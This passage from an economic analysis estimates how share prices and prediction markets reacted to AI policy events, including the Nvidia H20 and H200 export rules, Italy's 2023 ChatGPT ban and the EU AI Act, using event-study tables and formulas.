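Nvidia closed at $104.49 on Wednesday, down $7.71 or 6.9%, according to *Stock Market Update* (2025). AMD fell 7.4% and the Philadelphia chip index 4.1%. But the whole market was falling, with the S&P 500 down 2.24% and the Nasdaq down 3.07%, according to NBC10 Philadelphia. Associated Press (2025) noted that companies around the world were warning that the trade war made their forecasts less certain. Selling grew in the afternoon after Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gave a gloomy speech about the economy.

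The abnormal return depends heavily on b, Nvidia's assumed sensitivity to the market. The table uses the S&P 500 as the market and ignores the constant a, which is tiny over one day. With about 24.4 billion shares, Nvidia was worth $2.74 trillion before the news. The last two columns divide the abnormal loss by one year's lost profit, a comparison explained below.

| Assumed b | Expected return | Abnormal return | Abnormal loss | Years of lost profit, JPMorgan estimate | Years of lost profit, Jefferies estimate |
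|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.2% | −4.6% | $127 billion | 16 | 25 |
| 1.5 | −3.4% | −3.5% | $96 billion | 12 | 19 |
| 2.0 | −4.5% | −2.4% | $65 billion | 8 | 13 |
| 2.5 | −5.6% | −1.3% | $35 billion | 4 | 7 |

A value of b near 2 is reasonable for Nvidia in this period. On 9 April, when President Trump paused most of his new tariffs, the S&P 500 rose 9.5% and Nvidia rose about 19%. With b at 2, the market's movement accounts for about two thirds of Nvidia's 6.9% fall. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, as it was for the Diffusion rule, so none of the four estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

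The timing of the fall suggests that the closing prices understate the reaction. Nvidia fell almost 7% in after-hours trading on Tuesday, according to Lim, and was still down 5.8% before the market opened on Wednesday. Powell didn't speak until that afternoon, so his remarks are unlikely to explain most of the drop. The after-hours price is an imperfect measure too, because few people trade at that hour and index futures were also falling.

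One reason the market model may subtract too much is that Nvidia is part of the market. It made up roughly 5.5% of the S&P 500, so its own fall took about 0.4 percentage points off the index. Without Nvidia, the index would have fallen about 2.0% instead of 2.24%. More generally, suppose a piece of news changes Nvidia's value by A and affects no other company. If Nvidia's weight in the index is w, the index moves by w·A, and the model subtracts b times that. The measured effect is

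A·(1 − b·w)

With b at 2 and w at 0.055, the measured effect is only 89% of the true effect. Correcting for this changes the estimate from −2.4% to −2.7%.

Spillovers to other companies can create a larger bias. The ban hit AMD directly, and it may have made investors more worried about every company that depends on AI spending or on trade with China. The size of this spillover is unknown, but if the H20 news caused half a percentage point of the fall in the other companies, correcting for both effects gives an abnormal return of −3.7%. A narrower benchmark makes the problem worse. Nvidia fell 2.8 points more than the chip index, but that index contains Nvidia, AMD and several of their suppliers, so subtracting its return removes much of the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

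The choice of window matters about as much as the choice of b. Nvidia fell another 2.9% on Thursday 17 April, while the S&P 500 rose 0.1%, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 4/17/2025* (2025). Including that day takes the cumulative abnormal return to −5.5% with b at 2, or −7.6% with b at 1. Investors may still have been reacting to the ban, and analysts had published new estimates late on Wednesday. But a House of Representatives committee had also opened an inquiry into Nvidia's sales in Asia, so Thursday's fall may not reflect the ban alone.

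### How long investors expected the loss to last

Headlines said the ban had cut Nvidia's value by more than $250 billion in two days. The $5.5 billion charge explains almost none of that drop, since it was a one-off cost equal to 0.2% of the company's value. AMD's charge was about 0.5% of its value, yet its shares fell by nearly the same percentage as Nvidia's. Investors must have been reacting to an expected loss of future sales, or to something else that affected both companies.

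JPMorgan's analyst estimated that Nvidia would lose $15 billion to $16 billion of revenue over the full year, according to Yahoo Finance Canada, and Jefferies' analyst estimated $10 billion. If the after-tax profit margin on this revenue were 50%, slightly below Nvidia's overall margin at the time, one year of the ban would cost Nvidia $7.75 billion at the midpoint of JPMorgan's range and $5 billion on Jefferies' estimate. The last two columns of the table show how many years of such losses would equal the abnormal fall in market value.

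Future profits are worth less than present ones, so the implied losses last longer than the table suggests. If investors discount at 10% a year, losing a fixed amount of profit every year forever costs ten times that amount. The 8 years in the row for b = 2 then correspond to a loss lasting about twenty years. Several entries exceed ten, which makes sense only if investors expected that the lost business would otherwise have grown. Even the smallest entry implies a loss lasting about six years.

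This looks different from the blacklistings in the previous section, where a 2.5% fall in suppliers' shares was consistent with a few years of lower profits. Investors seem to have written off much of the Chinese market for Nvidia's AI chips. They may instead have expected a shorter ban but taken it as a sign of wider controls, Chinese retaliation or a longer trade war. In that case, the price fall would reflect those fears as well as the loss of H20 sales, and dividing it by lost H20 profits would overstate how long investors expected the ban to last.

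The analysts may also have underestimated the lost sales. In late May Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion, less than it had warned of, but said it would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. At that rate the yearly loss would be about $32 billion, twice JPMorgan's figure. If investors already suspected this in April, every number of years in the table should be cut by at least half.

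### Did the reversal give the money back?

On the evening of 14 July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. The table shows trading on the next day and on the other main dates. The last column again assumes that Nvidia moves twice as much as the S&P 500.

| Trading day | News | Nvidia | AMD | S&P 500 | Nvidia's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
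| 16 April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | −6.9% | −7.4% | −2.2% | −2.4% |
| 15 July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | +4.0% | +6.4% | −0.4% | +4.8% |
| 11 August 2025 | 15% of China revenue goes to the government | −0.4% | −0.3% | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| 8–9 December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales for a 25% fee | +1.4% | +1.7% | −0.4% | +2.3% |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | −4.1% | −5.6% | −1.9% | −0.3% |
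| 18 November 2026 | Nvidia has stopped H200 shipments | −2.9% | +5.3% | −0.2% | −2.4% |

Nvidia's share price had passed its April level by mid-May, two months before the reversal, because demand for AI chips and the whole market had recovered. The effects of the ban and the reversal are therefore best compared using the abnormal change in Nvidia's market value on the day of each. The change should be measured in dollars rather than percentages, because Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July and the same Chinese business was a smaller part of it.

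With b at 2, Nvidia's July gain was about $190 billion, compared with an April loss of $65 billion over one day or about $145 billion over two. With b at 1, the July gain was about $180 billion and the two-day April loss about $200 billion. Depending on b and the length of the April window, the July gain was either nine tenths of the April loss or almost three times as large. The chip index rose only about 1.3% on 15 July, so most of Nvidia's gain was not part of a general rise in chip shares.

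What can the two events identify together? Take p, q and V from the previous section's formula: the prior probability of the ban, its chance of lasting, and the loss if it did last. Let s be the chance, after the July announcement, that the sales would really resume and continue. If nothing else changed between April and July, then

April fall = (1 − p)·q·V

July rise = (q + s − 1)·V

That makes two equations with four unknowns. If investors took the July promise as certain, s is 1 and the rise is q·V. Dividing the fall by the rise then gives 1 − p, which shows how strongly investors had expected the ban. The two events still can't separate V from q, since a certain loss of $190 billion has the same expected value as an even chance of losing $380 billion.

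The estimates of p vary too widely to inspire much confidence. With b at 2, the one-day loss gives p = 0.66 and the two-day loss gives 0.24. The lower estimate fits better with the reports of a paused plan. With b at 1, the two-day loss gives a p below zero, which is impossible. Either investors doubted the promise, so that s was less than 1, or noise in the prices was large enough to distort the calculation, or something had changed since April. Nvidia's May figures were one such change. They showed that the Chinese business was larger than analysts had thought, which would raise V and make the July gain exceed the April loss even if investors' views on policy had stayed the same.

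### A licence to sell to customers who may not buy

In August, at the US government's request, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Both companies' shares barely moved on Monday 11 August, after the deal was reported over the weekend. If half of H20 revenue is profit, a fee of 15% of revenue takes up to 30% of the profit. Thirty percent of Nvidia's $190 billion gain in July is $57 billion, or 1.3% of its market value by August, which is well within the normal variation in its share price. The arrangement may also have helped Nvidia, because a government that earns money from a licence has a reason not to withdraw it.

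China's government proved to be the bigger obstacle. It questioned the security of the H20 at the end of July and discouraged companies from buying it. On 17 September the *Financial Times* reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia's shares fell 2.6% that day, and the S&P 500 fell about 0.1%. Investors who bid up the shares in July were right that Washington would issue licences, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

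One explanation for this is that Chinese chips could replace the H20, and the share prices of Chinese chip designers offer some support. Cambricon, which makes AI chips, rose by its 20% daily limit on 22 August, when news outlets reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20. But the AI company DeepSeek had said the day before that its latest model used a number format suited to forthcoming Chinese chips, so Cambricon's jump had at least two causes.

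On Monday 8 December 2025, after the market closed, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25% cut. A press report had appeared during Monday's trading, so the event window has to include both Monday and Tuesday. Nvidia rose 1.7% on Monday and fell 0.3% on Tuesday. Its abnormal gain over the two days was about $100 billion, roughly half its gain in July.

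The gain was smaller this time, even though the H200 is a much better chip than the H20. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the policy change would cut the performance gap between chips subject to strict controls and those China can get from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The December decision therefore went well beyond undoing the April ban. Three other facts would each have shrunk the reaction. The fee was higher, and at 25% of revenue could take up to half the profit. Press reports in November had already said that officials were considering H200 sales. Investors had also just seen Beijing reject the H20.

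There were also reasons to doubt Washington. The US formally eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and imposed the 25% charge as a tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review such licences, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A buyer planning a data centre around the H200 had to consider whether it could get more of the chips two years later.

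Sales over the following months fit the pessimists' view better. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" so far. China let in the first deliveries case by case in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue.

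### November 2026

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

This is hard to use as a second test of what the Chinese market was worth, because Nvidia had just lost Jensen Huang, its co-founder and the leading advocate of sales to China. He resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia fell 4.3% that day and AMD rose 5.9%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

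Four days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. Jefferies estimated this could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At Nvidia's current rate of sales, that is around a tenth of revenue, close to the 8% to 10% JPMorgan had estimated for the H20 ban. Nvidia fell 4.1% amid a broad sell-off in AI shares, but its abnormal return was only −0.3% with b at 2. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) described the sell-off without mentioning the rule.

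Investors may have thought Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere. Kress said total revenue would not suffer because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for newer chips. If b was 1, though, the abnormal return was −2.2%. The rule also covered AMD, which fell more than Nvidia, and it may have caused part of the wider sell-off, as the H20 ban may have on 16 April 2025.

The first trading day after the halt is also hard to interpret. Nvidia had reported revenue of $115.8 billion, against about $109 billion expected, and its forecast for the next quarter beat analysts' estimates even without any licensed sales to China. The shares rose after hours but lost the gain on Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). The Chinese news service 财联社's *美股收盘：英伟达再挫3%创16月新低，标普五连跌* (2026) reported that the shares closed down 2.9%, at their lowest since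 June 2025, while the chip index rose 0.1%. It also reported that Nvidia's new chairman had opened the earnings call by ruling out Huang's return.

AMD's 5.3% rise that Wednesday supports the leadership explanation. If investors had taken the halt to mean that American chipmakers were losing China, AMD should have fallen too. It had also risen when Huang resigned, as investors looked for companies that might take customers from a weakened Nvidia. The board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November and Nvidia rose 31.5%, before falling 5.9% on Tuesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). So much of Nvidia's value apparently depended on who ran it that the loss of $2.4 billion a quarter in Chinese sales can hardly be detected in its share price.

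## Italy's ChatGPT ban and the EU AI Act

Export controls mainly affect companies that make or buy advanced chips. Laws on the use of AI apply to far more companies, including employers and hospitals that only buy AI tools. But AI is a small part of the business for most of them, so any effect on their share prices is harder to detect.

Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT out of the country almost without warning in March 2023, and it returned four weeks later. Investors had years of notice of the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and many of its strictest duties will not apply until December 2027. The ban was a bigger surprise, but a four-week interruption should have cost companies very little. News about the Act came out gradually, though its effects could last for decades.

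### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after finding a flaw that had exposed users' chat histories and personal information for nine hours. On 31 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, published an order for OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses the same day. It had 20 days to report how it would comply, or it could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check and letting users object to the use of their data in training.

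In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the ban to estimate how much investors thought ChatGPT was worth to Italian companies. The Garante acted on privacy grounds, so the timing should have been unrelated to those companies' profits. It also had no earlier public dispute with OpenAI that would have led investors to expect a ban.

The economists measured exposure to generative AI with industry scores from Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who had asked ChatGPT which tasks in each occupation it could do or speed up. Finance, information, professional and technical services, and company management scored highest. The Italian sample had no firms in company management, and the economists dropped finance because European bank shares were in turmoil that spring. That left information plus professional and technical services as the high-exposure group,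 and all other industries in the sample as the low-exposure group.

A long-short portfolio that bought the exposed Italian firms and sold the others lost 1.5% in the three days after the announcement and 5.48% by the end of the ban. Technology shares might have done badly all over Europe that month, so the economists matched 228 Italian firms to 228 firms in the rest of the EU and the UK, from the same industries and with similar size and profitability. They then took the return gap between exposed and other firms in Italy and subtracted the same gap among the matched firms abroad (a difference-in-differences design). The result was −8.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −16% to −2%.

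This figure does not measure a fall in share prices. The regression coefficients imply the following returns during the ban, relative to low-exposure firms outside Italy and controlling for size, volatility and other firm characteristics.

| | Low-exposure firms | High-exposure firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched firms abroad | 0 | +4.7% | +4.7 points |
| Italian firms | +2.7% | −1.3% | −4.0 points |
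| Italy minus abroad | +2.7 points | −6.0 points | −8.7 points |

Exposed Italian firms did 4.0 points worse than other Italian firms. The remaining 4.7 points come from exposed firms abroad doing better than other firms in their countries. Those points belong in the estimate if AI enthusiasm lifted the exposed firms abroad and would have lifted exposed Italian firms too without the ban. If exposed firms abroad rose for some other reason, such as good earnings, more than half of the 8.7% is unrelated to ChatGPT.

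Other ways of sorting the firms gave similar numbers, though some are weak measures of exposure. One used Google searches for AI in the countries where a firm's shareholders live, and gave −6.8%. This measure reflects who owns a company more than whether its staff use ChatGPT. Another counted mentions of AI topics in earnings calls and again gave −8.7%, but GPT came up in none of the 80 Italian calls and machine learning in only one.

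Annual reports provide better evidence. Within the exposed industries, the effect was about 11 points larger for Italian firms whose 2022 reports mentioned AI often, although this estimate is only borderline significant. The effect was close to zero for the other firms in those industries. Expert.AI, a Milan-listed software company that had just launched a product using GPT, fell about 8% on the day of the announcement. The ban plausibly hurt a few companies like this one.

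### Too large for a short ban

The main estimate is oddly large for a four-week ban. As a rough calculation, if a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, losing one month's profit would justify a fall of 1/240, or about 0.4%. To justify 8.7%, the company would have to earn nothing for 21 months. Even the 4.0-point gap within Italy would require almost ten months of zero profit, and companies such as engineering firms and broadcasters can still earn money without a chatbot.

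Italian users also had ways around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered, while use of tools that get around internet blocks rose. The paper that replaced this draft, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir, 2024), found more mixed effects, with less experienced users briefly producing more and better code without ChatGPT. Neither version suggests a lasting loss of output, although employees of listed companies may have found the ban harder to avoid than freelance programmers did, because company networks often restrict tools for bypassing blocks.

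Investors may have feared a much longer ban. In the formula used for the AI Diffusion rule, a complete surprise moves the price by q·V, where q is the chance that the measure lasts and V is the loss if it does. Suppose permanently losing ChatGPT would have cut the value of exposed firms by 20%, a very high figure for a service only four months old. An 8.7% fall would then imply a 44% chance that the ban was permanent, and the 4.0-point gap would imply a 20% chance. But OpenAI was already offering remedies by 6 April, and Bertomeu and colleagues write that most observers expected access to return.

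The timing doesn't fit this explanation well either. Exposed Italian shares should have recovered as a settlement became more likely. Instead, most of their relative loss came after the first three days. Bertomeu and colleagues interpret the drift as more investors gradually taking the ban into account, but a window of 20 trading days also includes a lot of confounding news. For example, Telecom Italia was taking bids for its fixed-line network that April, and the industry classification puts telecoms companies in the information sector. Because the regression weights firms by market value, news about one large company could have moved the estimate considerably.

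The confidence interval is probably too narrow because the standard errors treat the firms' returns as independent, even though the study in effect has one ban in one country and two exposed sectors.

Bertomeu and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis around an event that should not produce the effect: Moody's lowering of its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022. Exposed Italian firms did 2.5 points worse over the following days, which is not statistically significant. But that gap is at least as large as the 1.5% loss of the long-short portfolio in the three days after the ban, so a gap of that size seems fairly ordinary. In the same test, small Italian firms and firms that often mentioned AI each did 9.6 points better than others, and both differences are highly significant. The two estimates and their standard errors are identical, so one may be a copying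 mistake. If either is right, gaps as large as the study's main result can open within a week without any ban on AI.

### What happened when access returned

Exposed Italian shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after 28 April. The study suggests that the ban may have led investors to expect more regulation and so lose confidence in these firms' future. Investors had reason to expect this. Data protection authorities in France, Spain and Germany opened their own inquiries in April, Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July, and the European Parliament voted in June for a stricter version of the AI Act.

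However, the matched firms make this explanation harder to defend. If investors had marked down exposed firms across the EU because they expected stricter EU law, the difference-in-differences design would have removed most of that effect. The gap should also have been clearly larger when the economists compared Italian firms only with British ones, which are outside the EU, but they report similar results. For expected regulation to explain the 8.7% gap, investors would have had to expect Italy to be unusually strict for years. That is possible, since the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, although according to the newsletter techieray the fine was annulled on jurisdictional grounds in March 2026.

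The simpler explanation is that much of the gap came from news unrelated to ChatGPT. If so, restoring the service would not have closed it. By contrast, Nvidia's shares rose by several percent in a day after the H20 ban was reversed, a clear sign that investors had cared about that ban. In Italy, neither the ban nor its end produced a significant reaction in the market as a whole. Gains and losses among listed companies may have roughly cancelled out, as the study suggests, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

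Young firms did 6.8 points worse than older ones, and small firms 7.1 points worse than large ones, again relative to the firms abroad. According to the study, this is a sign that ChatGPT helps newcomers catch up with established companies. If so, a ban protects the large incumbents that dominate a stock market index, which would help explain why the index barely moved. But the estimates for young and small firms have the same weaknesses as the main estimate.

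### Analysts and trading costs

The ban may have affected financial analysts as well as companies, and the study has a better comparison group for analysts. It covers 177 analysts who followed 112 Italian firms. About a third of the analysts were in Italy, based on the country codes of their office phone numbers. Analysts in Italy and abroad were following the same firm in the same month, so news about that firm cannot explain a difference between them.

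During the ban, the chance that a firm's analysts in Italy issued at least one forecast fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to its analysts abroad. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later journal version by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, adds more direct evidence from software that detects machine-written text, which indicates that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban.

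This is the most convincing result from the Italian ban, although its baseline is only January to March 2023. Italian analysts may issue fewer forecasts every April, because most Italian companies have published their annual results by then and the 25th is a national holiday. A comparison with April 2022 would help rule that out.

The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share, is often used as a sign of how unevenly information is distributed among investors. Spreads on Italian shares widened by about 3 percentage points relative to the firms abroad, nearly twice the whole sample's average spread of 1.6% of the share price. The economists argue that investors without ChatGPT found it harder to digest company information. The increases were smaller for firms with more analysts, more foreign shareholders or more institutional shareholders.

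Losing a chatbot for a month seems unlikely to have roughly tripled the cost of trading Italian shares. A more ordinary possible cause is that the exchange operator Euronext moved Italian share trading to a new platform on 27 March, four days before the ban. The move could have changed the spreads themselves or how data companies recorded them, and foreign shares would not show the same jump. A platform change, too, might have had less effect on large, heavily traded companies, which tend to have more analysts and institutional owners.

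### The first reaction to the AI Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal had 85 articles and nine annexes, and still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states (Kirch, Pearce and Dayanim, 2021). It sorted AI systems by risk, banning a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation, and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Kahn (2021) reported that the rules could become a de facto standard for much of the world. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, predicted significant costs for European businesses and consumers.

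Investors do not seem to have treated the proposal as bad news for every company that used AI in Europe. In *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Chen, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that firms with both a deeper EU presence and faster growth in AI hiring earned higher share returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, for firms with a stable and concentrated EU presence, and for those with earlier compliance experience. Company size, general foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it.

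The economists use "jurisdictional capital" to mean experience with EU regulation that helps a firm deal with the new rules. A company that already has European lawyers and compliance staff can adapt its AI products more cheaply than a rival without them. The rival may then raise its prices or stay out of Europe. Consistent with this, firms that had a deep EU presence and were expanding in AI increased the EU share of their revenue when their competitors were less established there. Their EU sales may not have grown, however, because the share would also rise if revenue elsewhere fell.

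The higher returns may instead reflect relief, if investors had expected a harsher proposal. Companies using a lot of AI in Europe, especially high-risk AI, had the most to fear from strict rules, so they would have gained the most from a milder proposal. The result for firms with compliance experience fits jurisdictional capital better, but not decisively, because those firms may also have had the most regulation to worry about. A draft had leaked about a week earlier, so prices probably already reflected some of the news, good or bad.

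### Why a relative gain can hide a loss

Even if jurisdictional capital explains the result, the result does not show that the Act raised the total value of companies. In this invented example, the proposal helps nobody.

| Change in value | Slow AI hiring | Fast AI hiring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small EU presence | 0% | −3% | −3 points |
| Large EU presence | −1% | −2% | −1 point |

Fast AI hiring is associated with a loss of 3 points among firms that are new to Europe, but only 1 point among established ones. The interaction between EU presence and AI hiring is the difference, +2 points. A study of this kind would report that investors valued the combination, even though every firm with a large EU presence lost value. Abnormal returns would not solve this problem, because they exclude any loss that all firms share.

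Companies' own statements are more consistent with the law being costly for them. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* found warnings about the law in several annual filings, and the consulting firm Gartner wrote that complying "may impose significant costs on our business". Such warnings are weak evidence of how large the costs would be, since companies list almost any risk that might later lead to a lawsuit. They are also compatible with the IMF result, because Gartner could face higher costs and still do better than a competitor with less experience in Europe.

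### From the proposal to the delays

The 2021 reaction is also weak evidence of how investors viewed the law that the EU eventually passed, because they were judging a draft written before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, and raised the maximum fine from 6% of worldwide turnover to 7%. Investors in April 2021 could have priced in these changes only as part of a vague expectation that the law might become stricter or looser.

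In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from August of that year to December 2027, according to Risk Management Magazine's *What Risk Managers Need to Know About the EU AI Act* (2026). Unlike the H20 reversal for chips, this delay is unlikely to provide a useful second observation, because its effect on a company's value would be small. This can be illustrated with a company that would lose 1% of its value to the duties' recurring costs if they began on time. At a discount rate of 10%, starting those costs sixteen months later would save about 12% of their present value, or 0.12% of the company's value.

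A typical share moves by more than ten times that amount on an ordinary day. The Commission had also proposed a delay in November 2025, so investors had months to anticipate the postponement. A large reaction would make sense only if investors took the postponement as a sign that the duties might never apply. The reaction would then be evidence about their view of European politics more than about the cost of compliance.

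Evidence from outside the stock market points to small effects so far. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The AI Act, one year on* describes a study in the journal *AI & Society* that covered six years of patents, medical device approvals and venture capital funding and found no statistically significant and lasting change after the Act was announced. This is evidence against an early exodus of AI companies, but it doesn't show what the high-risk duties will cost, because they have not yet begun. The response was more visible in news coverage. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that its news-based measures of AI risk peaked around the Act and American AI rules.

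### American rules on AI

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is a closer American counterpart to the Act than the chip rules are. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) sorted American companies into five groups by how much their earnings calls discussed AI. Over the ten trading days after the order, the most exposed group did 1.84% worse than the least exposed, with a t-statistic of −2.49. The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest firms, which is consistent with investors expecting regulators to focus on established AI companies.

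The window is a serious problem, though. It starts the day after the order, so it misses the market's first reaction, and it includes two weeks of other news. Falling interest rates helped push the S&P 500 up by almost 6% over those ten trading days. When the market moves that much, a small error in b, the assumed sensitivity to the market, can look like an effect of the news, as in the Geithner study. If the estimates overstated the difference in b between the two groups by 0.3, that alone would produce a gap of about 1.8%. Shen found no such gap after the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that the method worked in those two weeks.

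Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the market reaction is hard to interpret. He had promised to do so during the campaign, so it came as little surprise, and a large American data-centre project and DeepSeek's R1 model both moved AI shares within days.

Share prices are no use for measuring what investors believed about California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very expensive AI models to adopt safety plans, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most at stake, had no listed shares. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was listed but worth about $2 trillion. If the bill had cost Alphabet $100 million a year forever, the loss at a 10% discount rate would have been $1 billion, or 0.05% of its value. Investors could therefore have had firm views about the bill, and even traded on them, without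 detectably moving Alphabet's share price.

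## Prediction markets and the November 2026 US elections

Prediction markets can put a price on events that are too small to move the shares of a company like Alphabet, such as the veto of SB 1047. The elections of 3 November 2026 are a good test of how much these markets help reveal investors' beliefs about AI, because traders had staked more than a billion dollars on the results and AI shares moved sharply over the next two days.

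### From a price to a probability

A contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win the Senate is a fair bet at 59 cents for someone who thinks they have a 59% chance. People who think the chance is higher buy, people who think it is lower sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. The price is only an approximate probability. In September 2026, Polymarket's *2026 Midterms*, a page of live prices from one of the two popular American exchanges, showed these quotes.

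| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Democrats win both houses | 60 cents |
| Democrats win the House, Republicans the Senate | 32 cents |
| Republicans win both houses | 11 cents |
| Republicans win the House, Democrats the Senate | 2 cents |
| Total | 105 cents |

Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities must add to 100%. The simplest correction is to divide each price by 1.05, which lowers the chance of a Democratic sweep from 60% to 57%. The extra five cents probably come from the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell. On the same page, the contract for a Democratic Senate cost 59.4 cents, slightly less than the one for a sweep, although a sweep requires winning the Senate. Trading costs would have cancelled out the profit from trading on such a small inconsistency, so a difference of a point or two between contracts means very little.

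Fees and delays distort the prices of unlikely events the most. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, its contract costs 4 cents, and the exchange will settle it in six months. A trader can buy the opposite contract for 96 cents, and it is worth 98 cents on average. The expected gain is 2.1% before fees, about what a government bond yielding 4% a year pays over six months without the risk, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Many gamblers also like cheap bets with large payoffs. As a result, prices overstate the chances of unlikely events and understate those of likely ones, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. A 4-cent price for a drastic AI law is therefore poor evidence that traders take the idea seriously.

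In a thinly traded contract, a single buyer can move the price by several points. Position limits, which cap how much one trader can stake, may stop better-informed traders from pushing it back. Trading volume varies a lot between contracts on the same election. *Kalshi's midterm trading tops $1.4 billion* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that by election day, traders on Kalshi, the other popular exchange, had traded $251 million on a contract on control of Congress, but only $21 million on one on the Texas governor's race.

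Prices can also reflect inside knowledge. Many employees of an AI company may know a model's release date before the public does, and officials know when they plan to sign a rule. If they trade, the price becomes more accurate, but it reflects what a few insiders know, so researchers can learn little from it about what investors in general believed. Outsiders who fear betting against insiders may also stay away, which reduces trading.

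Forecasting sites such as Metaculus combine predictions from users, who do not buy or sell contracts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), for example, uses the median answer to a Metaculus question on when a developer will announce the first general AI system. Users can forecast events decades away without tying up money, and their forecasts contain no insurance premium. However, a user who is sure that the crowd is wrong cannot profit by correcting it. Most users are also not the people who set share prices, so their forecasts are weaker evidence of what investors believe.

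### The record of accuracy

*Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz) concludes that prediction markets generally make smaller errors than polls and professional forecasters. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) found that markets also largely beat late polls at predicting the winners of several key races in the 2026 elections.

The Brier score is a better test of forecasts than counting correct winners, which treats a 51% favourite and a 99% favourite alike. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Kalshi's election-day odds were 93% for a Democratic House, 73% for a Democratic Senate and 71% for the Democrat James Talarico in the Texas Senate race. All three events happened, so these forecasts score 0.005, 0.07 and 0.08. Traders gave Gina Hinojosa,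 who won the Texas governor's race, only a 35% chance, which scores 0.42. The average is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. But four results from one night are close to a single observation, because the same national swing towards the Democrats decided all of them.

Grigera Naón describes two bad misses elsewhere. Traders gave the losing candidate about an 80% chance in Brazil's presidential runoff in October, and about 95% in a Wisconsin primary in August. Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%", and favourites at 95% should indeed lose one time in twenty. Only a large sample of contracts can show whether they lose more often than that, because journalists write about the surprising misses and ignore the favourites that win. Within Texas, WBAP's *Polymarket Saw Paxton's Texas Defeat Coming* (2026) lists hits in congressional races and misses in statewide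 ones.

### From a contract to a share price

When the chance of an outcome rises by Δp and a share price moves by ΔP, the slope ΔP/Δp estimates V, the outcome's full effect on the share. Snowberg and colleagues found in this way that a Bush victory in 2004 was worth about 2% to the S&P 500. To use the whole night's trading, they fitted a line to the changes in each half-hour:

ΔP = α + β·Δp + e

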